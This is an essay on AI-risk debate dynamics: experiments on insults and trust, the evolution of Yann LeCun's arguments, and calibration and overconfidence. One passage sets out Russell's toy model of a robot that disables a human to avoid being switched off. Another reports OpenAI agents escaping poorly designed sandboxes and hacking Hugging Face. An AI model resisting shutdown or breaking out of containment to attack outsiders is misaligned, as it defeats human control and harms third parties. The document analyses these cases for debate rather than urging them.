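Hostility would still be worth using if it damaged the target more than the speaker. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) measured how much different attacks reduce belief in a scientist's claim. Its participants were 439 American students and then 199 adults from across the United States. They rated a series of obscure or invented claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder prevents some cancers, from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). Half of the claims stood alone, and the others came with one sentence that criticised the research or the researcher. The table shows how far support fell compared with the same claim on its own.

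| What the extra sentence told readers | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist invented data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist invented data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
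| Other researchers in the field thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four attacks did not differ significantly in their effect, and the last two had no significant effect. Learning that a scientist had taken money from the manufacturer hurt the claim as much as learning that the study had no control group. The claim was almost unaffected when people learned that colleagues thought the scientist sloppy, although Goldman includes the opinions of other experts among the things novices should look for.

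This result is unpleasant for anyone who wants a fair debate, because it rewards attacks on motive. Calling an opponent stupid attacks their competence, which may lose the speaker some goodwill without making the audience doubt the opponent's claims. Calling the opponent corrupt may work as well as finding a real flaw in the argument, and it takes far less effort. Both sides of the AI debate can make this accusation, since each can point to the other's financial interests.

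Barnes and colleagues, however, presented each attack as an established fact with no visible accuser, whereas in a real quarrel the accusation usually comes from a rival. Gierth and Bromme (2020) came closer to this in *Attacking science on social media*. They showed 144 people, mostly German students, Facebook posts about studies of homeopathy, genetically modified food, crime by refugees and childhood vaccination. Below each post, a commenter concluded that the study could not be taken seriously because the researchers were incompetent, they had a conflict of interest, their methods were unsuitable, or the subject was too complex for definite claims. In a second experiment with 160 people, the commenters had the title "Dr." and posted on a page reserved for scientists.

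No type of comment changed people's agreement with the study's claim more than the others. Prior attitudes towards the topic mattered much more. Comments about motives produced the lowest ratings of the researchers' integrity in both experiments, but the difference was significant only against comments about incompetence in the first and comments about methods in the second. Ratings of expertise did not depend on the type of comment. As in the debate about vocabulary software, the researchers seemed less honest, but people still thought they knew their subject.

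Participants agreed most with the comment that the subject was too complex, although it was the politest of the four and came closest to pure dismissal. When a fellow scientist made this comment, participants also found the study less credible than when a fellow scientist alleged incompetence. Someone could similarly dismiss warnings about AI by saying that the technology's future is too complicated for anyone to predict. This sounds modest, and a listener may not notice that it addresses none of the arguments. Gierth and Bromme included only posts with a critical comment, so they can compare the attacks with each other but cannot show how much harm any of them did.

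An angry comment may also harm some experts more than others. In *When the public disagrees*, Nowak and Krämer (2025) showed 301 Germans a social media post in which a fictional expert relied on either scientific evidence or personal anecdotes. The comment underneath was neutral, critical but factual, or angry. Angry comments lowered trust in the expert mainly when the post relied on anecdotes. This is somewhat reassuring for experts who face abuse online, provided they cite evidence and readers recognise it as evidence.

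### When ridicule persuades

Hostility does not look self-defeating in every experiment. In *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016) played Hungarian adults a four-and-a-half-minute recording claiming that bankers, Jews and the European Union secretly controlled events. Participants then heard a rational rebuttal, a mocking one, an appeal for empathy with the people the theory blamed, or a weather forecast. They rated their belief in the conspiracies before and after this second recording, and the researchers analysed answers from 709 people.

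Mockery reduced belief by 0.11 standard deviations and rational argument by 0.13, each roughly three points on a scale from 8 to 88. Empathy and the weather forecast had no significant effect. The researchers also compared final beliefs with those of people who had heard the weather forecast. By this measure, belief was lower by 0.27 standard deviations after rational argument (p = 0.011) and by 0.20 after mockery (p = 0.059, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05). The effects of argument and mockery are too close to tell apart, so these results don't show that argument works and ridicule does not.

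The mocking recording also dealt with the same logical flaws as the rational one. It made fun of people who believe that lizards run the world, so most listeners could laugh without feeling attacked. Orosz and colleagues intended this because they thought that listeners would give up a belief to avoid resembling people who looked ridiculous. *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, a study of people who had left conspiracy communities, suggests instead that mockery is ineffective and may make believers defensive. Both could be true if ridicule discourages people with a passing interest but fails with committed believers.

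Ridicule doesn't help an outsider find out who is right, because people who drop a belief out of embarrassment would do so whether or not it was true. If one camp makes extinction from AI sound like the plot of a bad film, or the other makes every sceptic sound like a company stooge, some listeners will change their minds, but that will depend on how good the jokes are rather than on the evidence.

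An average can also hide large movements in opposite directions. *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* describes an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people read uncivil comments on a blog about nanotechnology. Readers who already opposed the technology came to see it as riskier, and supporters came to see it as less risky. Tkotz and colleagues expected their uncivil article to polarise readers too, but opinions varied about as much after it as after the neutral one (standard deviations of 22 and 20 points). One likely reason is that nobody had a prior opinion about an invented vocabulary program. Many people do have opinions about AI, so nanotechnology is the closer comparison.

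### Whether audiences get worse at telling who is right

If hostility lowers trust in everybody equally, an audience becomes more cynical but no worse at recognising experts. What matters is the difference in trust between speakers who are right and speakers who are wrong, compared with how much individual ratings vary:

discrimination = (average trust in right speakers − average trust in wrong speakers) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

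Suppose listeners rate two speakers out of 7. The speaker who is right gets an average of 5 and the speaker who is wrong gets an average of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. Discrimination is then 1. If ratings follow a bell curve and a listener's two ratings vary independently, the listener will rate the right speaker higher about 76% of the time. Now suppose an outburst lowers a speaker's rating by 0.7 points, about the drop Tkotz and colleagues found for integrity and benevolence.

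| Who is hostile | Average trust: right / wrong speaker | Listener rates the right speaker higher |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.0 / 4.0 | 76% |
| Both | 4.3 / 3.3 | 76% |
| Only the wrong speaker | 5.0 / 3.3 | 89% |
| Only the right speaker | 4.3 / 4.0 | 58% |

On these assumptions, mutual abuse does not reduce listeners' ability to tell an expert from a non-expert, but an expert who loses patience with a calm non-expert reduces it a great deal. The reduction is smaller if listeners rely on perceived expertise, which fell by only 0.27 points in the same experiment. They would then still rate the right speaker higher about 70% of the time.

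Testing whether real audiences behave like this would require varying both whether the speaker is right and whether the speaker is hostile, which the experiments described so far did not do. König and Jucks varied the speaker's tone and job. Tkotz and colleagues asked for a single rating of both scientists together, so their data cannot show whether readers preferred one to the other. *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness* (2025) compared gentle and harsh satire with a control condition among 723 people, but measured trust in a single scientist talking about renewable energy. Most of the aggressive speakers in this research were scientists, often defending mainstream positions on climate or genetically modified food. The claim that hostility lowers trust in right and wrong speakers alike is therefore an extrapolation, since the researchers hardly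 ever tested a hostile speaker who was wrong.

A trial by Till, Niederkrotenthaler and Naderer (2025), *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, comes closest to measuring discrimination, although it was designed for another purpose. Most of the 470 German-speaking adults in the trial watched a real influencer make the clearly false claim that medical science rests on lies. Some of these viewers then read critical comments that attacked him personally, some read critical comments that gave facts, and some read two of each kind. Every set also included four comments supporting him.

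| Critical comments | Trust in the critics (1 to 5) | Trust in the influencer (1 to 5) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 2.78 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| Facts | 3.28 | 1.47 | 1.81 |
| Both | 3.30 | 1.37 | 1.93 |

Personal attacks lowered trust in the critics by half a point and did no measurable extra harm to trust in the influencer. This shrank the trust gap between the critics, who were right, and the influencer, who was wrong, by about a quarter. When the attacks were mixed with facts, the critics lost no trust. This is some evidence that audiences will forgive an insult if a real answer comes with it, although here the insults and the answers came from different commenters.

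The last column of the table is a subtraction, and Till and colleagues did not test whether those values differed between groups. Their participants were also unusually keen on science and gave the influencer very low ratings even when nobody had commented, which left little room for an attack to lower his rating. No set of comments changed participants' trust in scientists or their belief in conspiracies. Because the critics were always right, the trial cannot show what happens when the person who is wrong starts the insults.

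The experiment by Nowak and Krämer suggests that hostility might sometimes help audiences recognize experts. Angry comments hurt the expert who used anecdotes more than the expert who used scientific evidence, which would make the two easier to tell apart. People who use scientific evidence can still be wrong, but using it is a better sign of expertise than most of the things these researchers varied.

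None of these experiments used a message about AI. An experiment that did would need claims already known to be true or false, such as old predictions about AI's abilities, and could use calm and insulting versions of messages from both accurate and inaccurate forecasters.

Even with such an experiment, an outsider would need to know how often hostility comes from people who are wrong. The reader who disliked Yudkowsky's condescending dialogue gave one reason to treat contempt as a warning sign. Many careful people are unlikely to have all made silly mistakes, so a writer who says they have may be misrepresenting them. Yet people who are right also lose their tempers. Yuan mentions a paediatrician who called parents opposed to vaccines "dumb people" and a newspaper columnist who called them "public enemies", and both had the medical evidence on their side. Audiences also distrust styles that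 have nothing to do with error. *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* cites an experiment in which people trusted the writers of health posts less if they wrote "myocardial infarction" instead of "heart attack".

How much an insult should change an outsider's trust in a speaker depends on how often experts and non-experts insult their opponents. If 20% of experts and 40% of non-experts do it, an insult has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, and an outsider who began at even odds should become 33% confident that the speaker is an expert. If 30% of each group do it, the ratio is 1, and the outsider should ignore the insult. The experimenters measured how much an insult reduces trust in the speaker, but not how often experts and non-experts insult people, so their results cannot show whether audiences give hostility too much weight or too little.

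## Does hostility make a critic argue worse? The case of Yann LeCun

The experiments above measured how hostility affects an audience, but Critch was worried about how it affects the target. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, he blamed rude advocates for making LeCun's arguments worse. LeCun has argued about AI risk in public for years, with both friends and opponents, so anyone can use his own words to check whether and when his arguments got worse.

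### The Facebook debate of 2019

In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an opinion piece in *Scientific American* called "Don't Fear the Terminator". They wrote that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun shared the piece on Facebook, and other researchers argued with him in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces those comments.

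His main opponent was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. Russell replied that a machine needs no drive to dominate, because almost any goal gives it a reason to stay switched on. He described a toy model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off before it gets the coffee. The robot also has a button that switches off the human, and pressing it is the best plan for getting the coffee.

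A little algebra shows where the two sides disagreed. Let the coffee be worth 1 to the robot, and let p be the chance that the human switches it off before it gets there. Leaving the human alone is then worth 1 − p on average. Let r be the chance that attacking the human ruins the errand, for example because other people retaliate, and let c be a penalty that the designers attach to attacking people. Attacking is worth 1 − r − c, so the robot attacks when

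r + c < p

Russell's model sets r and c to zero, so the robot attacks however small p is. Zador replied that r would be large, since killing people is dangerous for any robot that isn't all-powerful. LeCun replied that designers would make c large, and would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave such safeguards out. If p is 0.01, a penalty of 0.05 is enough to protect the human. The AI safety advocate Richard Mallah answered that there are too many exceptions to write them all into an objective. Russell added that nobody could work out the right objective in advance. He wanted engineers to build machines that are uncertain about what people value and that leave alone anything whose value is unclear.

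LeCun also pointed out that the robot no longer needs to survive once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of delivering coffee but not of an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, the example that had started the argument. He thought that people could change a machine's objectives when problems appeared, that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to neutralise a rogue one would always win if it had similar computing power.

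LeCun cited his own employer, Facebook, as an example of people correcting bad objectives, saying it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved the opposite, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only very stupid engineers would do. LeCun answered that companies and governments correct side effects all the time. He said he thought he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects emerge. He suggested that they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with objectives nobody could change.

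That was a fair statement of the dispute, and LeCun wrote it while believing Russell had insulted him. He complained in the thread that Russell had called him stupid in a 2017 *Vanity Fair* article, but the passage he pasted does not contain the word. Russell had called LeCun's view "simply and mathematically false" and added that people had explained the point to him "in very simple terms". Calling a view false is only criticism, but the remark about simple terms is condescending, and LeCun took it as an insult. Nobody in the LessWrong thread supplied a documented example of this kind.

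Russell was sarcastic to Zador as well, asking whether 2 + 2 stops being 4 because one of the 2s could have been a 3. LeCun's harshest words, such as "moronic", described the objectives that imaginary engineers might give a machine. Bengio kept the discussion going by asking LeCun to respond to Russell and then summarising what each side had and hadn't answered.

Both men left some arguments without a full answer. Russell's only response to the idea of defensive machines was that they were terrifying and that the National Rifle Association would approve. When LeCun claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such", Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity. LeCun did not respond to it. Nobody replied to Bengio's last comment, that mistakes become more harmful and leave less time for correction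 as machines become more powerful.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, later reviewed the thread and found good points and confusion on both sides. He thought the participants should have discussed how likely seeking power is to be a system's best strategy, or how likely the system is to learn to seek it, given realistic beliefs about its environment and objectives. In the terms used above, Russell showed that r + c can be smaller than p, and Zador and LeCun showed that it can be larger, but nobody estimated how often each would happen.

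### The Twitter exchange of April 2023

By the time LeCun argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter in April 2023, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and the open letter had called for a pause. LeCun said that warnings of extinction were irresponsible and were harming people, including teenagers. He also argued that societies already use laws to control superhuman entities, namely corporations, and could control AI similarly.

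Yudkowsky denied that corporations are superhuman in the way that matters. He argued that putting many people together does not produce a much better thinker. Meta's employees could overrun one defender if they were armed with spears, he wrote, but Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large group of people led by four grandmasters. A LessWrong reader objected that most economic work is more like fighting than chess, because more people can do more of it at once. Others noted that corporate law has a poor record even with ordinary companies, citing the East India Company, which raised armies and ruled much of India.

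LeCun's weakest claim was that, at worst, engineers would fail to make AI systems safe and "we won't deploy them". This assumes that developers would recognise the danger in time and that every company would then hold back. Yudkowsky's chess example addressed neither assumption. Later in 2023, LeCun explained his confidence by saying that customers and regulators would put huge pressure on companies to get rid of unaligned systems. That pressure would help with faults that show up in ordinary use, but not with the case that worries advocates most, a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to withdraw.

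Both men were rude. LeCun accused Yudkowsky of scaremongering. Yudkowsky reminded LeCun that he was a senior employee of Facebook and had contributed to "a *lot* of cases of teenage depression". This was a personal attack, and it did not address whether warnings about extinction also harm teenagers. In another post from that time, LeCun wrote that people learn to avoid deluding themselves by doing a PhD and getting their work through peer review. A reader wondered whether he meant this as a dig at Yudkowsky, who has no degree.

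The reaction on LessWrong was harsher than the exchange itself. One writer described LeCun's position on corporate law as "Obvious Nonsense" and accused him of bad faith, and a commenter called him a troll. Another commenter thought the forum was being uncharitable to a man who had helped invent deep learning.

### From "scaremongers" to "deluded"

LeCun's public language became more contemptuous over the next few years. The AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes him calling the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" that summer. In October, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of spreading fear so that regulation would protect their companies from competition. He feared that a few companies would end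 up controlling AI. But he wrote that he knew Hassabis to be sincere.

He was less careful in a post called "The Doomer's Delusion", which Muffett copied in full in *It’s nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism*. The post presented his opponents' supposed reasoning as a numbered list that ran from "AI is likely to kill us all" to banning open source AI (models that anyone can download and modify) and scaring the public. Some advocates do want to restrict open models, but LeCun treats everyone who fears extinction as part of one dishonest campaign. In the dataset *Yann LeCun Tweets*, he proposes a "DeTuring Award" for people who try to put society off computers with "imaginary risks". He also shared a joke about the psychology of "AI alarmists" that called Bengio a "hopelessly naive idealist", and admitted that he had giggled.

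LeCun made his harshest and most recent remarks in an October 2026 interview with Fortune, after he had left Meta and founded AMI Labs (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He called effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and has funded much work on AI risk, "super toxic", and said its followers inside AI companies suffer from "paranoia". He described Amodei as "completely deluded" and later as "crazy".

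### LeCun's case and the replies to it

These insults can distract from a serious position. In Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), LeCun argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are useful products but a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He said they cannot plan because they cannot predict the consequences of their actions. He proposes systems that learn an abstract model of the world and use it to predict what happens next. If he is right, warnings that assume language models will soon become superintelligent concern the wrong technology.

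Russell had answered a version of this in 2019, when LeCun said that there was no point in arguing about autonomous AI until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design". Russell replied that we don't need to know how a future system will achieve its objectives to see that a more capable system with the wrong objectives would be a problem. LeCun's own definition of intelligence supports Russell's argument. In a discussion with the historian Yuval Noah Harari for the French magazine Le Point, LeCun defined intelligence as perceiving a situation, planning a response and acting to achieve a goal. Any machine that met this definition would have a goal, and Russell needs to assume little else. LeCun's company is trying to build machines that can predict and plan, so his criticism of language models does not make his own research programme safe.

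The claim that language models cannot plan is also hard to reconcile with the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The agents acted without human direction. LeCun may mean planning in a stricter sense, such as predicting physical events, but agents that can break into another company's computers can already do harm.

His second main claim is that engineers can build good objectives into a machine. He compares AI safety to making aircraft or cars safe. Engineers build a prototype, test it on a small scale, fix what goes wrong and only then deploy it widely. Most technologies became safe this way, and it does not require anyone to foresee every fault. Bengio replied in 2019 that the method works only if people can survive the mistakes and have time to correct them. So the two sides disagree largely about how much warning people will get and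 whether companies will stop when warned.

LeCun blames the recent incidents on bad engineering and considers such incidents "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, but their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep them away from outside systems, were "leaky and horribly designed". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible, and even an OpenAI safety researcher listed the laboratories' poor grasp of cybersecurity among the main reasons AI might do great harm.

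A leaky sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company. If they were doing what OpenAI had asked, they harmed an outsider as a means to an assigned goal, much as Russell's robot does. LeCun's diagnosis also undermines something he said in 2019, when he compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes and asked why we would be "so stupid" as to leave them out. By his own account, one of the world's leading laboratories has now built the equivalent of very bad brakes. He could answer that engineering progresses this way, since OpenAI can repair a sandbox and nobody died, but his position then depends on every failure being repairable.

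### Whether his arguments got worse

The table compares what LeCun said on the same topics in three periods.

| Topic | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would AI threaten humanity by accident? | No, existential threats must be explicitly designed | No, AI would have to be "specifically designed" to take over | Not worried "at all" |
| How will people stay in control? | Safeguards, updated objectives, defensive machines | Laws, market pressure, refusing to deploy unsafe systems | Better sandboxes and human oversight |
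| Is the danger close? | No, nobody has a design for an autonomous machine | No, nobody has a "semi credible design" | No, language models are a dead end |
| What is wrong with his opponents? | They miss the point | They scare people, and some want to control AI | They are paranoid, deluded or pushing an agenda |

The first three rows hardly change. In both 2019 and 2023, LeCun compared arguing about the safety of machines nobody had designed to discussing the sex of angels, and cited the virus as proof that something simple can kill something intelligent. Someone who thinks these are bad arguments should think they were already bad in 2019, before most of the events that might have made them worse.

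The way he dealt with objections did change. In 2019 he admitted that "there will be mistakes, no doubt", agreed that designing objectives is hard and looked for common ground with a man he thought had insulted him. In the Fortune interview he attributed his opponents' beliefs to paranoia, which does not answer their reasons. His earlier argument had also relied on the absence of agents, but he did not seem to treat their arrival as relevant to it. In these respects his reasoning has become worse, or at least he shows less of it.

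But the comparison is lopsided. The 2019 thread is nearly complete and involved expert opponents who kept pressing him, whereas Forlini chose quotations from a café conversation and, as a journalist, had good reason to pick vivid ones. LeCun also argued well in public after 2019. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, written by someone who disagreed with much of what he said in that 2024 interview, described him as "articulate / thoughtful". In the podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that he fears the concentration of power in closed AI systems more than any other danger from AI, which is a reason to oppose the advocates' policies without thinking them mad.

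### What insults do to the people who receive them

Research gives Critch limited support. In *Negative Persuasion via Personal Insult* (1967), the psychologists Robert Abelson and James Miller had a speaker insult people while arguing with them in a park. The people he insulted moved away from his position. Critch's account seems to depend on this effect, but the study involved a single conversation with a stranger and measured what people believed rather than how well they argued.

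A related idea became famous as the backfire effect, in which people who read a correction believe the false claim more strongly than before. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported it in *When Corrections Fail* (2010), where conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion became more likely to believe that it had them. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants, and reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) that none produced the effect. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock also found no backlash when they gave Americans information that contradicted their views on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty.

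The failed replications show that people don't usually become more stubborn just because someone contradicts them. An advocate who tells LeCun plainly that he is wrong should therefore not expect to entrench his view. But these corrections were polite, so the replications do not refute the idea that insults harden people.

Other experiments come closer to measuring how well people think. In *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance*, Arieh Riskin and colleagues (2015) had 24 hospital teams treat a simulated premature baby. The teams that first heard mildly rude remarks from a visiting expert diagnosed and treated the baby less well. Rudeness can evidently make skilled people think worse for a short time, but the effect would have to last for years for what advocates did before 2020 to explain what LeCun said in 2023.

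Committing to a view in public could also make a critic defensive for that long. In a 1989 study, Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people to write down their thoughts on controversial issues and told some of them that they would have to justify their views to someone else. People who had not yet stated an opinion, and did not know what their listener thought, considered more sides of the question. People who had already committed themselves mostly looked for ways to defend what they had said. LeCun has been committed in public since at least 2019, so he might have become more defensive even if every opponent had been courteous.

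### Other explanations for the change

The simplest alternative is that LeCun sincerely holds a stable opinion and has lost patience. Someone who thinks a fear is baseless will probably argue carefully against it when few people share it, and more angrily when governments start to act on it. He also believes the fear itself does harm. The Decoder reports that he called AI doomsayers "apocalyptic cults" and said that pessimists become depressed and give up. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, reports his similar complaint that warnings of mass unemployment were making high-school students depressed. He had said the same about warnings of extinction three years earlier. If he is right about the harm, it is a good reason to be angry with people who exaggerate, but it isn't evidence that they are exaggerating.

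His employers' interests explain some of the timing. Meta released its models openly, so rules against open models would have hurt it. In 2023, LessWrong readers suggested that LeCun was writing with Meta's personnel department in mind, but another replied that he could have kept quiet. If Meta had been the main cause, he should have softened after leaving, but he became harsher. This is only a partial test, because he now has an interest in AMI Labs. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that AMI Labs builds world models for industry. Its approach competes with the language models that Amodei's company sells.

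Social media also encourages short, combative posts, and LeCun was writing them before the quarrels of 2023. The Next Web (2021) describes him spending hours on Twitter attacking a journalist's article about Facebook, in a dispute that had nothing to do with AI safety advocates. One jibe was that one can write about AI fairness "without paying attention to journalistic fairness". In the same spring as his exchange with Yudkowsky, he explained his objections to a pause in a friendly conversation with Ng (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*). But the medium cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2019 debate took place on Facebook, and he called Amodei deluded while having tea with a reporter.

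A LessWrong commenter also suggested that LeCun made little effort against Yudkowsky because he saw him as having lower status. The commenter predicted that LeCun would think harder, and perhaps change his mind, if a ban on large AI models gained political support. Someone replied that more effort would only produce cleverer reasons for the same conclusion. Status would explain why LeCun answered Russell and Bengio point by point but lectured Yudkowsky about PhDs, though not why he later laughed at a joke about Bengio or dismissed the head of one of the world's leading AI companies as crazy.

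Those targets are a problem for Critch's account too. Bengio had been very courteous to LeCun in 2019, so if LeCun were answering rudeness with rudeness, Bengio should have been the last person he mocked. Resentment can spread from a few rude people to everyone who agrees with them, but an account that allows this can explain almost any insult.

Part of the decline may also lie in how his opponents perceived him. In April 2023, a LessWrong writer wrote that LeCun believed AI posed "zero threat". A reader pointed out that the linked post did not say or imply this, and the writer edited the line. After the Munk Debate that June, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* judged that LeCun did not seem very familiar with instrumental goals. But he had spent much of the 2019 thread arguing about them and had summarised Russell's argument accurately. People who have heard an opponent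 reject their best argument several times may start to assume that he never understood it.

Another quarrel suggests that hostility does not necessarily stop LeCun from changing his mind. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had long criticised deep learning, and he and LeCun fell out badly after Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, in November 2022 and withdrew it within days. Marcus writes in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that "insults were hurled", and the pair briefly considered suing for libel. Soon afterwards, by Marcus's account, LeCun was describing the limits of language models in words that Marcus could have written. Marcus is not a neutral witness, and Meta had an interest in pointing out the faults of a rival's chatbot, but LeCun appears to have moved towards Marcus's position during their feud.

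On this evidence, advocates were sometimes rude to LeCun, and he later became more contemptuous and less willing to concede anything, but the link between the two is weak. He argued well in 2019 against a man he thought had insulted him, and the clearest change came later, when AI became a political and commercial issue. Rudeness may have contributed to that change, but the record can be explained without it.

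### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could collect LeCun's replies to objections from 2015 onwards, remove names, dates and insults, and ask people who do not know the hypothesis to score how well each reply answers the objection. They would also need to score the objections for hostility. If LeCun reasons worse when people insult him, he should give poorer answers to rude objections than to polite ones on the same subject, in the same week and on the same platform. This comparison would hold his employer and the medium roughly constant, but it would miss any slow build-up of resentment.

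To detect a slow effect, researchers would need to compare him with other critics who share his views but received less abuse:

effect of hostility = (change in LeCun's score) − (average change in the other critics' scores)

Suppose that LeCun's average score fell from 7 out of 10 before 2020 to 4 afterwards, while the other critics' average fell from 7 to 5. Two points of his decline would then be due to whatever affected everyone, such as the politics of AI after ChatGPT, and hostility could explain at most one point. It could explain that point only if his score and theirs would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful because few of them were as famous as LeCun or worked for a company with as much at stake. The private messages that Critch mentioned would help show how much abuse LeCun received and when. LeCun's own account of whether it affected him would also help,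 although people often misjudge why they stopped listening.

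## Overconfidence and why audiences reward it

In 2026 LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about AI wiping out humanity. Yudkowsky is about as sure that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and his 2025 book with his colleague Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. LeCun and Yudkowsky can see the same research and incidents, so at least one of them is probably much surer than the evidence allows. His overconfidence may not hurt him much, because psychologists have found that sounding sure usually helps a speaker until people discover a mistake.

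### Calibration and the Brier score

Overconfidence means stating a claim with more certainty than one's evidence or past accuracy supports. A speaker is well calibrated if about 80% of the things they call 80% likely turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Someone can be very sure without being overconfident. In a lottery with ten million tickets and one prize, for example, anybody can be 99.99999% sure that a particular ticket will lose. Blunt phrasing doesn't always express certainty, since a person who says "this plan will fail" may mean that it probably will. And a researcher who gives a 40% chance to a theory that nearly all colleagues reject holds an unpopular view without claiming to be certain of it.

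The Brier score measures how well stated probabilities match events. For each claim, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the claim came true or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. A speaker who says 99% about ten claims and is right about eight scores

(8 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.99²) ÷ 10 = 0.196

Nearly all of this comes from the two misses. A speaker who says 80% about the same ten claims scores

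(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.160

| Claims that came true, out of ten | Score for saying 99% each time | Score for saying 80% each time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 0.196 | 0.160 |
| 7 | 0.294 | 0.220 |

A speaker who says 99% about ten claims gets a better Brier score than one who says 80% if at least nine of the claims come true, and a worse score otherwise. Someone who claims no knowledge and says 50% about everything scores 0.25, which is better than the score of a speaker who says 99% and is right seven times in ten. Good calibration alone doesn't guarantee a good score. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

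People can become well calibrated with practice. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports on a three-year tournament in which thousands of people forecast hundreds of events. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, though they were slightly overconfident, especially when they were most certain. They had the advantage of answering questions with deadlines and learning the outcomes.

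### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Suppose one person puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 90% and another puts it at 20%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores will be 0.81 and 0.04, where lower is better. But we couldn't conclude from this one outcome that the second person's estimate was more accurate, because events that are 90% likely still fail to happen one time in ten.

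Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, so the more optimistic forecaster will always score better, however great the danger was. A warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts. Goldman suggests checking the same people's smaller claims, but this helps only if skill at predicting next year's AI systems carries over to predicting extinction.

### How confidence passes for knowledge

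In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone tested whether people prefer overconfident advisers. College students assessed two fictional financial advisers who gave the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and his confidence made him seem more knowledgeable. According to Wake Forest University, where Stone worked, people judged that the more confident adviser had been right more often "even when that is not the case".

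An investor who prefers the more confident adviser can end up with worse forecasts. In a hypothetical example, two advisers predict that each of 24 stocks will rise, one with 70% confidence and the other with 95%, and 17 do. The advisers are right equally often, but the first has a Brier score of 0.207 and the second 0.265. Lower scores are better, so the second adviser's score is worse than the 0.25 earned by saying 50% every time.

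Overconfidence also brings status within groups. Cameron Anderson, Sebastien Brion, Don Moore and Jessica Kennedy (2012) asked business students which names, events and books they recognised from a list of historical items that included invented entries, such as "Queen Shaddock". The students who claimed to know the most invented entries had the highest status in their project groups by the end of the semester. In the researchers' work, overconfident people spoke first, dominated the conversation and deferred little to others, so their colleagues treated them as competent. Overestimating one's knowledge differs slightly from giving a forecast too high a probability, though the same person may well do both.

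*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless something suggests that the situation is highly certain. Advisers can also seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if this lowers their average confidence. This makes sense because someone who is 90% sure about one question and 55% sure about another seems to have thought about each. A speaker who is equally certain about AI timelines, consciousness and quantum physics gives reflective listeners no sign of having done so.

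### What happens when people learn of an error

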